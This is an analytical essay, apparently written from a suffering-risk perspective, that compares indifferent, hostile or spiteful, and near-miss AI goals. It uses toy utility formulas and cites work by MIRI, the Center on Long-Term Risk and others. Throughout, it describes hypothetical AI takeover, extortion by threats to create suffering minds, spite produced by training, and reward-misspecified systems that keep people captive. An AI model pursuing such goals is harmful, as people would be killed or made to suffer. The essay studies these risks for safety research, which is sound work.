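# Indifferent, hostile and near-miss AI goals, and whether near misses are the worst

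## What the question is and the ideas it needs

A common worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people will build a system more capable than themselves whose goals they do not share. Those goals could be wrong in different ways, some perhaps much worse than others. Suppose there are three equally powerful AIs, each able to remake the Earth and settle other planets. The first only wants to make paperclips. The second wants people to suffer. The third wants people to be happy, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong. The question is which of the three is worst.

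The paperclip maker, a stock example in the field, has no wish to harm people. It kills them to use their bodies and their planet as raw material, and then has no further use for them. The AI that wants suffering is clearly worse, because it has a reason to keep its victims alive. The third AI is harder to judge. A few writers, most of them concerned with reducing suffering, argue that it could also be worse than the paperclip maker, even though it sounds like a partial success. Their reasoning is that it has a reason to fill the universe with minds and may be mistaken about what makes their lives good.

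The answer also depends on how likely each AI is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, thinks most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill everyone, and far fewer would lead to fates worse than death. He would still make a special effort to avoid even a tiny chance of those fates, because they are so bad. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, likewise expects most possible goals to be indifferent to suffering. So an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably resemble the paperclip maker. But developers try to give AIs human values, and the dispute is about which goals lie close to those values.

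### Outcomes worse than extinction

A worse-than-extinction outcome is one worse than everyone dying quickly. Yudkowsky calls the risk of such an outcome "hyperexistential", and his benchmark is an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. The definition specifies a quick death because a slow and agonising extinction could itself be a worse-than-extinction outcome.

Existential risk is the older and wider term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover both the destruction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that this definition groups extinction with futures full of suffering, which many value systems would rank as far worse than extinction.

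This is why there is a separate term, suffering risk or s-risk, for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on such risks, defines the term slightly differently, by whether the suffering is large relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. In its example, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones counts as an s-risk. That future would still have ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, and many people would prefer it to an empty universe.

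An outcome can also be worse than extinction without being an s-risk. If an AI kept a few thousand people alive in misery for decades, that would be worse for them than a quick death, but the scale would be smaller than that of many wars. Being an s-risk and being worse than extinction are therefore separate properties, though the scenarios that trouble writers on near misses usually have both.

Estimates of the probability of s-risks differ, partly because the category is so broad. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats them as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right if suffering that arises as a side effect is much more likely than suffering that some agent wants.

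### Goals, and a formula for comparing them

In this literature, an AI's goal is whatever it steers the world towards. DiGiovanni separates terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which serve some other goal. Harm can also be terminal or instrumental. When an AI clears away a city to make paperclips, the harm is instrumental, and it would stop if the AI could make more paperclips by leaving the city alone. Harm is terminal when an AI wants people to suffer for its own sake, and such an AI will seek out people to harm.

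A utility function represents an AI's goal by assigning a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. An AI that maximises the function picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI's intelligence does not determine what those numbers are. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky, quoted his version of the thesis: "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge. If Yudkowsky's version is right, the three AIs at the start could be equally powerful and have quite different goals.

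An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it or, in a looser sense, from what humans value. An AI can be misaligned in one sense but not the other. Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, sorted bad AI outcomes largely by how much control the builders had. Sometimes the builders get exactly the goals they wanted and the goals are terrible, as when religious fundamentalists build an AI to punish sinners. In a "near miss", careful builders try to get things right but make a mistake. In the remaining cases, the AI has goals that nobody intended, which Gloor thinks would probably have nothing directly to do with sentient beings unless the AI's design copies the brain.

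Gloor's sorting is about how an AI came by its goals. To compare the goals themselves, a formula is handier. It is a teaching device, and no one builds AI this way:

**U = G + w·Ŵ**

U is the AI's utility function. W is actual human welfare, Ŵ (read "W-hat") is the AI's representation of human welfare, and w is the weight the AI gives Ŵ. G represents all the AI's other goals, such as paperclips, knowledge or a high score.

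An indifferent goal has w = 0, so humans matter to the AI only as means or obstacles. A hostile goal has a negative w, so the AI pursues harm to humans for its own sake. A near-miss goal has a positive w and a Ŵ that differs from W in a way that matters. A sign flip turns w into −w and leaves Ŵ as accurate as before, so the AI minimises what its makers wanted it to maximise.

Mathematically, a sign-flipped goal is a hostile goal. It deserves its own name because it arises when someone succeeds in representing human values and a mistake then reverses the result. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, counts sign flips among the near misses. Separate names are clearer because a sign flip is an error in w, while an ordinary near miss is an error in Ŵ.

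Some invented numbers can illustrate how the cases differ. Suppose an AI must choose one of four futures. Let W measure how good a future is, with zero for a world in which everyone has died quickly, so a negative W means worse than extinction. In the "false happiness" future, the AI creates minds that pass its test for happiness but are miserable.

| Future | G | True W | Flawed Ŵ | U if indifferent (w = 0) | U if benevolent (w = 1, Ŵ = W) | U if hostile or sign-flipped (w = −1, Ŵ = W) | U if near miss (w = 1, flawed Ŵ) |
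|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, no people | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| People flourish | 4 | 100 | 100 | 4 | **104** | −96 | 104 |
| False happiness | 4 | −40 | 120 | 4 | −36 | 44 | **124** |
| Torment | 4 | −100 | −100 | 4 | −96 | **104** | −96 |

Each AI picks the future with the highest U in its column. The indifferent AI builds factories and everyone dies. The benevolent AI lets people flourish, but if the sign of its U is reversed, it chooses torment, the worst future in the table. The near-miss AI rejects torment as firmly as the benevolent AI does and rates real flourishing highly. But it rates false happiness higher still, so it chooses that future, which scores −40, worse than extinction.

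The −40 is an assumption. If it were +40, the same error would give a world that is merely less good than it could have been. The case against near misses depends heavily on which figure is more realistic, and we can't tell that from the table.

The size of w matters as well as its sign. With an accurate Ŵ, flourishing beats the factories only if 4 + 100w is greater than 10, so w must be above 0.06. An AI with w at 0.05 cares about people but still kills them. A slightly hostile AI, with w at −0.05, does exactly what the indifferent one does, because tormenting people would mean giving up too many factories. These results assume that the AI must choose one whole future, not a mixture of them. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay on the forum LessWrong ("FAI" stands for friendly AI), points out that a superhuman AI would need to divert very little effort to charity to be the best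 thing that ever happened to humanity. If sparing the Earth takes few resources, a small positive w may be enough. By the same reasoning, a small negative w could lead to a small amount of cruelty.

The formula leaves out a lot. Humanity may have no single, coherent W, and Tomasik assumes one only for the sake of his example. W also covers only humans, whereas an s-risk can involve animals or digital minds. Gloor warns that an indifferent AI might run simulations of evolution, or fleets of robot workers, that can suffer, so an outcome scored zero in the table's first row could still contain an enormous amount of suffering. Some failures also don't come from the AI's goal. Gloor's near misses include an AI that cares about people in the right way but acts badly because its prior beliefs or its decision method are faulty.

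DiGiovanni and Tomasik also differ over what to call the suffering that a near-miss AI causes. DiGiovanni classes an AI with a flawed conception of happiness as an "agential" s-risk, meaning one that an intelligent being brings about intentionally. Tomasik calls the suffering in such a case incidental. Both descriptions fit the last column of the table, because the AI creates those minds on purpose but not in order to make them suffer.

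### Why thorough hostility needs an accurate picture of welfare

The hostile AI in the table finds the torment because its Ŵ is right. If its Ŵ were a crude measure, such as a count of smiling faces, a negative w would make it minimize the number of smiles. It could get that number to zero by killing everyone. The result would be roughly the same as the paperclip maker's, even though this AI works against what it takes to be human welfare.

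An AI needs a Ŵ that reflects what people love, what they dread and how much they can bear, whether it aims to make the world as bad as possible for them or as good as possible. Yudkowsky argues that any information sufficient to identify human values in full is also sufficient to identify their minimum. A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of his page found it hard to imagine how an AI could learn what humans value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, since valuing something mostly means preferring it to something else.

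The symmetry is rough, because pain is probably easier to specify than a good life. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in a footnote that more arrangements of matter amount to strong suffering than to something people would value highly. If so, a hostile AI whose Ŵ tracked pain and little else could do appalling damage, even if the damage fell well short of the worst possible.

Accuracy in Ŵ is also different from knowledge in general, because Ŵ is only the part of the AI's understanding that the weight w applies to. Any very capable AI, including the paperclip maker, would come to understand what people want. Tomasik says that an AI with a badly specified goal would surely work out what humans had intended, and that the question is whether it would care.

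### Goal space

Every choice of G, w and Ŵ gives a different goal. Goal space is the set of all goals an AI could have, with some measure of how far apart any two are. Tomasik describes human values as an extremely narrow subset of all possible values, so they occupy a very small region of goal space.

Which goals are closest to human values depends on how distance is measured. On a number line, w = 1 and w = −1 lie on opposite sides of indifference, but in a computer's memory they can differ by a single bit. Yudkowsky uses something like the second measure when he says that an AI that maximises human values is near one that minimises them, although he is describing the space of AI designs rather than of goals.

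### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote the best-known line about indifferent AI, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", adding that it can use your atoms for something else. By May 2012, the LessWrong draft argued that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never attempted friendliness. One commenter replied that people are far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), on the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one speaker wanted to know how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones, and expected to find out only by trying to build such systems. David Althaus wrote an explanation of near misses in 2014, which Tomasik's essay links to. The latest version of Yudkowsky's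 page on hyperexistential risk, originally on the website Arbital, is from December 2017. Tomasik's essay has no date, but it cites that page and recalls internet comments from 2017 and 2018, so the current text is from 2018 or later. Tomasik thought that sign flips and similar but more realistic errors might make near-miss AIs particularly dangerous, but added that he did not know enough to have firm opinions.

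## Goals that ignore humans and goals that oppose them

With an indifferent goal, w is zero, so the formula U = G + w·Ŵ reduces to U = G. The paperclip maker has no preference between two futures with the same number of paperclips, even if people flourish in one and starve in the other. It may still treat people well for a time. If it needs engineers to build its first factories, it could pay them generously until its machines can do the work more cheaply.

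### Why indifference could kill everyone

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a superintelligent AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because this helps it win, without any hostility toward them. The essay gives three reasons why an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people would kill them. First, people need air, water, sunlight and food, and almost any large project could use the same matter and energy. Second, people could build another AI with different goals, so the first AI would have reason to remove them even if they took up little room. Third, even if people posed no threat, the AI's self-replicating machinery could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. This slower death could be somewhat worse than the benchmark of a quick extinction, though the suffering would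 still end once everyone had died.

All of this takes enormous power. MIRI pictures a superintelligent AI as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by as much. People would probably lose any contest with such an AI. A weaker AI would have the same reasons to want their resources but might expect to lose more than it gained by fighting for them.

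An objection from economics is that even an agent that is better at everything can gain from trade. If an AI is a thousand times better than people at designing chips and only twice as good at growing potatoes, it does best to design chips and buy its potatoes. This is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, and some people take it as a reason to expect that AI will keep humans around. MIRI answers that the law stops holding when one side can gain more by overpowering the other than by trading. Horses lost their place in the economy once people had cars. Likewise, if a farmer's potatoes are worth 3 units to the AI and its machines could produce 50 units of value on the same land, trade won't save the farmer. This answer is convincing for an AI that can take the land with almost no effort or loss, but weaker for one that would first have to win an evenly matched war.

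An AI's goal would be indifferent to humans mainly because a goal has to refer to human welfare to be anything else, and most goals an AI could have don't. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us, since most of the world states an AI could want leave no room for human life. Not knowing which goal an AI will have doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning number doesn't give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* also treats indifference to our well-being as the default.

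But developers don't pick an AI's goal at random, since they train it on human writing and human judgments. MIRI replies that training tends to produce unpredictable substitutes for the intended goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food. On this view, developers can't yet make an AI pursue even a badly worded goal, so a goal close to human values would be a surprise.

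A taste for sugar is a poor guide to nutrition, but it is still about food. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might end up with a goal that is still about people, such as getting high ratings from them, but gives their welfare no weight. Such an AI would have a reason to keep people around.

### How much suffering an indifferent AI would cause

Claiming that near misses are worse than indifference requires saying how bad indifference is. In the mildest version, the AI kills everyone, farmed and wild animals die too, and the machines it then runs feel nothing, so suffering ends. A score of zero for the paperclip future refers roughly to this outcome.

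Lukas Gloor warned in 2016 about workers and simulations that suffer, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which he wrote with Kaj Sotala, explains how they could make the total amount of suffering much higher. The paper calls the workers "suffering subroutines", a term that covers any part of a larger system that can suffer, such as a robot or a program that does jobs for the main AI. Pain probably evolved to guide behaviour, perhaps because it was the simplest way to do so. An AI that needs a huge workforce might use pain for the same purpose. Humans evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but an AI that already controls everything may have no use for it.

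These workers might not have any pleasure to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers flight, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build an individual's skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would want its workers to avoid danger and damage, but it might not want them to build resources of their own, so it could leave out the positive emotions.

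The other route is simulation. An AI might want to know how humans behave under stress, or how often intelligent life evolves and whether it should expect to meet any. It could find out by simulating people, or the whole history of life on Earth, in enough detail that the simulated people and animals are conscious. They would suffer hunger, disease and predation, perhaps many times over, and the AI would delete them when it had its answer.

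Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an AI used a billionth of that capacity for suffering workers (the fraction is invented), there would be 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million for every person alive today.

Whether such a future is worse than an empty one also depends on how much happiness it contains. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish an astronomical suffering outcome, in which the suffering reaches the scale of an s-risk, from a net suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point. If they do so over the whole of history, it is a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Carl Shulman has argued that net suffering is unlikely because civilisations with even a slight leaning towards kindness would devote more resources to producing pleasure than pain. An indifferent AI in sole control has no such leaning,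 and nobody in its future sets out to make happy lives, so a fairly small population of miserable workers could make that future worse than an empty one.

The human parallel is factory farming. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and most of the suffering on farms comes from a desire for cheap meat, not from a desire to hurt animals. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, says people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If meat grown from cells became cheaper than animal meat, the same desire for efficiency could close the farms, much as machines reduced the demand for slave labour.

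An indifferent AI would drop a painful method just as readily once it had a more efficient one. The comparison with farming could understate or overstate the suffering such an AI would cause, though. Many people care about animals a little and the farms exist anyway, so an AI that didn't care about them at all would have even less to hold it back. But until recently meat had to come from an animal, while a superintelligent AI could choose from a vast number of ways to do a job, and perhaps few of them involve anything that can feel.

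We know least about what it takes to suffer. An AI that ignores suffering would create a lot of it by accident if very simple programs can suffer, but less if suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a worker avoids danger because danger would feel less good, and never suffers. An AI might also find that crude simulations answer its questions well enough. So zero is a reasonable guess for the value of the paperclip future, but the true value could be far lower.

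An AI that does care about people could cause the same kind of suffering. If it cares only about humans, or about minds enough like theirs, it might build suffering robots as freely as the paperclip maker would. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI whose goal is classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as good and suffering as equally bad. It might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones, because it accepts an estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. Suffering workers are therefore a reason to worry about nearly any AI that expands into space, and they don't show that an indifferent AI is safer or more dangerous than a near-miss one. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy without necessarily caring about the suffering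 of weaker creatures, but he leaves open whether it would cause more suffering than an AI under human control.

### Sadism, spite and punitiveness

In DiGiovanni's terms, the suffering in these examples is incidental, a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A hostile AI aims to cause harm and may use extra resources to do so, even when it could achieve all its other goals with fewer.

Some people will make an extra effort to hurt others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes a study in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on one of the "dark" personality traits, only the sadists turned up the noise once they realised the opponent would not fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy for the chance to blast the opponent.

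Sadism is a desire for others to suffer, which differs from spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Suppose a novelist wants her last book to come out after her death. A spiteful AI could still get what it wants by burning the manuscript once she has died, but a sadistic AI would gain nothing, because she could no longer suffer. The two motives usually go together, since frustrating people tends to make them miserable.

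Spite can target everyone, a particular group, or only wrongdoers. Spite towards wrongdoers is vengefulness, which is easy to confuse with punitiveness. *Measurement Research Agenda*, which Taylor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "punitiveness" for a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. This definition describes behaviour and leaves the motive open. A punitive AI may want wrongdoers to suffer, or it may just overestimate how much punishment it takes to deter them.

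Humans seem to mix the two. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand, which found that people choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent future ones. In economic games, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. Deterrence may explain why humans evolved a desire for revenge, but the desire now extends beyond deterrence. The belief that sinners deserve eternal torment is a more extreme example.

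A simple formula for a spiteful agent is

**U = own payoff − β × the other's payoff**

where β (beta) is the strength of the spite. This has the same form as the formula for a hostile AI, with the other agent's payoff in place of human welfare and β in place of −w.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 5 units of energy each, and A can use 2 of its own units to destroy all of B's. If A has no spite, it leaves B alone because it prefers having 5 units to having 3. If A is spiteful, with β = 0.5, leaving B alone gives it a utility of 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while attacking gives 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 3. A therefore attacks, even though this leaves it with 2 fewer units.

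A attacks whenever β is greater than 0.4, which is what A loses by attacking divided by the damage the attack does. If A lost only 0.05 units, it would attack at any β above 0.01. Very slight spite could therefore matter a great deal in an AI that can do a lot of damage at little loss to itself.

Spite also makes it harder to settle disputes. Suppose A and B are bargaining over 10 units. A fight would destroy 4 units and give each an even chance of taking the remaining 6, so each expects to get 3 from fighting. An agent that accepts a share of x gets a utility of x − β(10 − x), and one that fights expects 3 − 3β. Accepting is at least as good as fighting when x is at least (3 + 7β)/(1 + β).

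| β of both AIs | Smallest share each will accept | Shares for A that both will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.33 to 5.67 |
| 1 | 5 | exactly 5 |
| More than 1 | More than 5 | none |

Without spite, many deals are possible, because both sides want to save the 4 units that a fight would destroy. As β rises, each AI minds the waste less, since its opponent's losses count as gains. At β = 1, each cares only about being ahead. Macé and colleagues describe this effect in words and add that spite makes victory more attractive, because the loser is left with less. They note that spite doesn't by definition make conflict more destructive on average. It makes conflict more likely, because an AI that is unsure what its opponent will accept has less room for error.

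### Threats from an AI that hates nobody

An AI without spite might still do terrible things to win a conflict. Suppose an indifferent AI wants resources held by another AI that cares about people. The indifferent AI could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets the resources. Sotala and Gloor list this kind of extortion among the ways an AI might come to create suffering minds.

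A threat works best when it targets what the victim dreads most, so an indifferent AI that makes threats may design suffering as carefully as a sadist would. It uses its understanding of people only to make the threat effective, and the weight w that its own goal gives to people is still zero.

If the victim refuses, carrying out the threat takes effort and no longer seems to gain anything. But an AI might do it anyway, either to build a reputation for carrying out its threats or because it bound itself in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying bargaining methods that could prevent catastrophic conflicts, especially between AIs that can make credible commitments.

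Such threats could be tempting even if they usually fail. Suppose the AI gains 10 units if the victim gives in and loses 1 if it carries out the threat. If the victim gives in with probability p, an AI that has bound itself to follow through expects to gain 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. At p = 0.2, the threat is worth 1.2 units on average, even though the victim refuses, and the harm happens, four times out of five.

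If the AI knows that the victim will never give in, p is zero and the threat can only lose it a unit. Some proposed designs therefore try to make an AI a poor target for threats. Both sides would also do better by agreeing on a deal that avoids the harm, and very capable AIs may be good at finding such deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* concedes that the center's efforts to reduce conflict would make no difference if artificial general intelligence (AGI) always avoided damaging fights. Macé and colleagues think fights will sometimes happen because each side takes a calculated risk while uncertain how the other bargains.

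Threats to hurt people also work only on a target that cares about people. The paperclip maker doesn't, so nobody can blackmail it this way, and once it has killed everyone and has no rivals, it has nobody to blackmail either. Sotala and Gloor warn that even an AI with the modest goal of reducing suffering could give other AIs a reason to create suffering as leverage. This risk comes with building an AI that cares, whether it gets human values exactly right or is a near miss.

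Taylor's agenda lists "s-risk conducive properties", traits that could make conflicts between AIs more catastrophic. Some are abilities, such as acting autonomously or waging a large-scale conflict. Lacking an ability can also be dangerous, for example if an AI can't spot a solution that would benefit both sides. The list also includes tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers heavily. The goals on the list include spite, vengefulness and a tolerance or taste for risk, because an AI that doesn't mind gambling its resources will be more willing to fight. An AI that is indifferent to humans could have nearly all of these traits.

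### How training might produce spite

No developer is likely to ask for a spiteful AI. Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training might produce one anyway.

Spite can benefit an agent by acting as a commitment. If others believe that the agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they are more likely to give it what it wants. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the driver who seems to want a crash has an advantage. Training that includes many games like this could favour AIs that really do want the crash. But spite only helps in this way if the other players can tell what the agent wants. In the models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection doesn't favour such preferences when they are hidden.

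Spite can also come from the way developers score an AI. Suppose they keep whichever agent finishes with the most points. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3 improves its chances of finishing first, even though its own score falls. An AI that trains in many such contests may come to value the rival's loss for its own sake. Scoring each agent on its own total would remove this incentive.

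An AI might also pick up spite from people. If its training examples come from people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them, having a desire to retaliate is a good way for the AI to predict what they will do.

The remaining possibility is that a useful habit of punishment extends beyond the cases where it is useful. A group of AIs might learn to cooperate because each will punish any cheat forever. If the threat works perfectly, no AI cheats during training and none carries out the punishment, so training can't correct a punishment that is far too harsh. It may also be simpler for an AI to learn to want cheats to suffer than to learn to work out how much deterrence each case needs.

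These arguments are about what training could favour and don't show how often it happens. Macé and colleagues say they would change their view of the problem's importance if it became clearer whether developers will train AIs in such contests. They also observe that humans rarely have a general wish to do great harm to everyone, whereas vengefulness is found everywhere and hostility to outsiders is common. If the comparison with human evolution holds, a spiteful AI would probably be selective about whom it hated.

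### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk prefers indifference

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) says that if AIs end up misaligned, the Center would rather they were indifferent to us than malicious. It would also prefer them to be cooperative and to stay out of space. The agenda notes that powerful people who are sadistic or spiteful can cause a great deal of suffering, and that equally powerful AIs with these traits could cause something much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

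This reasoning is sound for strong hostility. An indifferent AI stops hurting people when it finds a more efficient method or wins its war, but a malicious one has a reason to keep hurting them and to get better at it. Slight hostility is harder to rank against indifference. An AI with a small negative w may act like the paperclip maker, and an indifferent AI with a vast suffering workforce could cause more misery than a mildly spiteful one that stayed on Earth. The Center's other preference, for AIs that don't go into space, may therefore matter as much as its preference for indifference.

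The same agenda also marks a change in what the Center on Long-Term Risk studies. The Center's earlier experimental work, which Taylor set out, was mainly about suffering that AIs might create deliberately in a conflict. The Center now also considers AIs that might want to create suffering without any conflict, which puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It has moved from mainly measuring such traits towards finding out how they emerge in language models and how to steer them. According to the agenda, no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so the Center is looking for findings that would be useful in many different futures. It still studies conflict, as its *Research* page lists a second current agenda, on bargaining between AIs.

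### Cases near the border

An AI that tortures prisoners only to win a war has an indifferent goal if it would stop as soon as torture no longer helped. While the war lasts, neither its prisoners nor outside observers could tell it from a sadist. Its behavior after the war might not settle the question either, because it could keep torturing to intimidate its next enemy. We could classify its goal only if we knew what it would do when torture brought no advantage, now or later.

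Suppose the AI is spiteful only towards a rival AI that shares human values perfectly. The rival's payoff is W, actual human welfare, so the spiteful AI's utility is its own payoff − β × W, which is the formula for a hostile goal. The AI is therefore in effect hostile to humans, even though it has no spite towards them as such, at least as long as the rival exists and still cares about people.

An AI could also keep people in misery as a by-product. According to MIRI, the most important method for making today's AIs behave is training them to give answers that human raters will score highly. If an AI trained this way came to value high ratings above everything else and then took over the world, it might keep billions of people alive in tiny cells, pressing an approval button all day. The AI wouldn't be aiming to make them miserable, and would replace them with contented raters if those took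 fewer resources. This outcome is still worse than extinction, and an AI that is indifferent to people could cause it if its goal required people.

This case also shows a limit of the formula, which can describe the same goal in two ways. We could say that ratings are part of G and w is 0, which makes the goal indifferent, or that w is 1 and ratings are the AI's Ŵ, a very bad representation of human welfare. Both descriptions give every outcome the same utility, so the AI behaves identically under either. The classification depends on how much of human welfare the ratings capture. A goal that counts only button presses leaves out health, freedom, friendship and nearly everything else people want, so it makes more sense to call it indifferent. If the AI's measure included all of those and got just one wrong, it would be a near miss.

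## Goals that almost match human values

A near-miss AI's picture of human welfare, Ŵ, could be wrong in several ways. The AI might lack a value, give one the wrong weight, or have a concept, such as happiness, that picks out the wrong thing. Engineers already meet small versions of these errors. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports how well AI agents trained on flawed rewards in four simulated environments did by the true reward. In its traffic-control examples, a system might care about both commuting times and carbon emissions but in the wrong proportion, or it might measure the average speed of cars instead of commuting time. It might also watch only the highways and push congestion onto local streets, which is a partial omission because the system values free-flowing traffic only in some places.

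In one case, the agent's reward covered only the speed of cars near a merge. The true reward fell suddenly as the researchers moved to more capable agents. A flawed reward can therefore look harmless until a more capable agent optimizes it.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that leaving out a single value can be ruinous. He imagines an AI that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another AI knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether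 this third AI is possible.

He claims only that more than one value is this important, not that every value is. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he calls making such a list a fool's errand.

Yudkowsky argues that the human kind of boredom is an accident of evolution, so a superintelligent AI need not see endless repetition as a waste of the universe. An AI has a reason to explore until it finds a very good option, but after that, most possible goals would favour repeating that option forever.

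These futures are empty, but nobody in them is in pain. If an AI spent eternity on one wonderful moment, many people would rate the result near zero, about the same as the paperclip factories. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore reasons to think a near miss could be as bad as extinction, but not worse. An AI that wanted novelty and conscious experience but had no sympathy might be worse, because it could fill planets with gripping stories of war and torture.

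People also disagree about whether the endless loop is worthless. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, each repetition of a blissful moment counts as much as the one before. The philosopher William MacAskill has been developing an alternative called the saturation view. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises it as holding that diversity has value in itself and that each further copy of the same type of life adds less. A future shaped by an AI without boredom would therefore be a terrible waste on the saturation view, even though it would be close to ideal on the total view.

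### How much one missing good matters

We can put numbers on an omission. Suppose health, friendship and variety have to share 3 units of resources, and an AI cares only about health and friendship. It gives 1.5 units to each and none to variety. Write a, b and c for the amounts of the three goods, and suppose that true welfare is

**W = √a + √b + √c**

The best plan gives each good 1 unit, so W = 3. The AI's plan leaves out one of the three goods but still gives W = 2 × √1.5, or about 2.45, which is 82% of the best value.

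Now suppose true welfare is the sum of the goods' logarithms, or their product. The table shows how welfare changes as variety shrinks and the other two goods split the rest equally.

| Units for variety | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | −1.56 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | −3.80 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 2.45 | falls without limit | 0 |

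The three columns differ in how far the goods can replace one another. With square roots, extra health and friendship make up for most of the lost variety. With logarithms or a product, no amount of health and friendship can make up for having no variety.

The table doesn't show that a world without variety is worse than extinction. That world's score in the logarithm column falls without limit, but so would the score if everyone died, because all three goods would vanish. Zero in that column is the score of an equal split, not of extinction. The product column ranks the same futures in the same order, and both extinction and a world without variety score zero in it. An omission can therefore destroy everything good about a future without making it worse than an empty one.

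Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on one greatly lowers the total. They compare it to a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. In their simple model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that just reaches the top quarter scores about 0.034, while the best that could realistically happen scores 0.48.

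A future can lose most of its possible value in this sense and still be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best that humanity could achieve, and on some of the views they discuss, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Most of us would be delighted to live in an ideal society that filled the Milky Way, but on those views it would have only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

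### When an omission does unlimited damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make the attributes compete. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of them, and the robot pushes that goal as high as it can. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so it wouldn't have finished.

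That isn't always a disaster, as the square roots show. For the damage to have no limit, two more conditions must hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact.)
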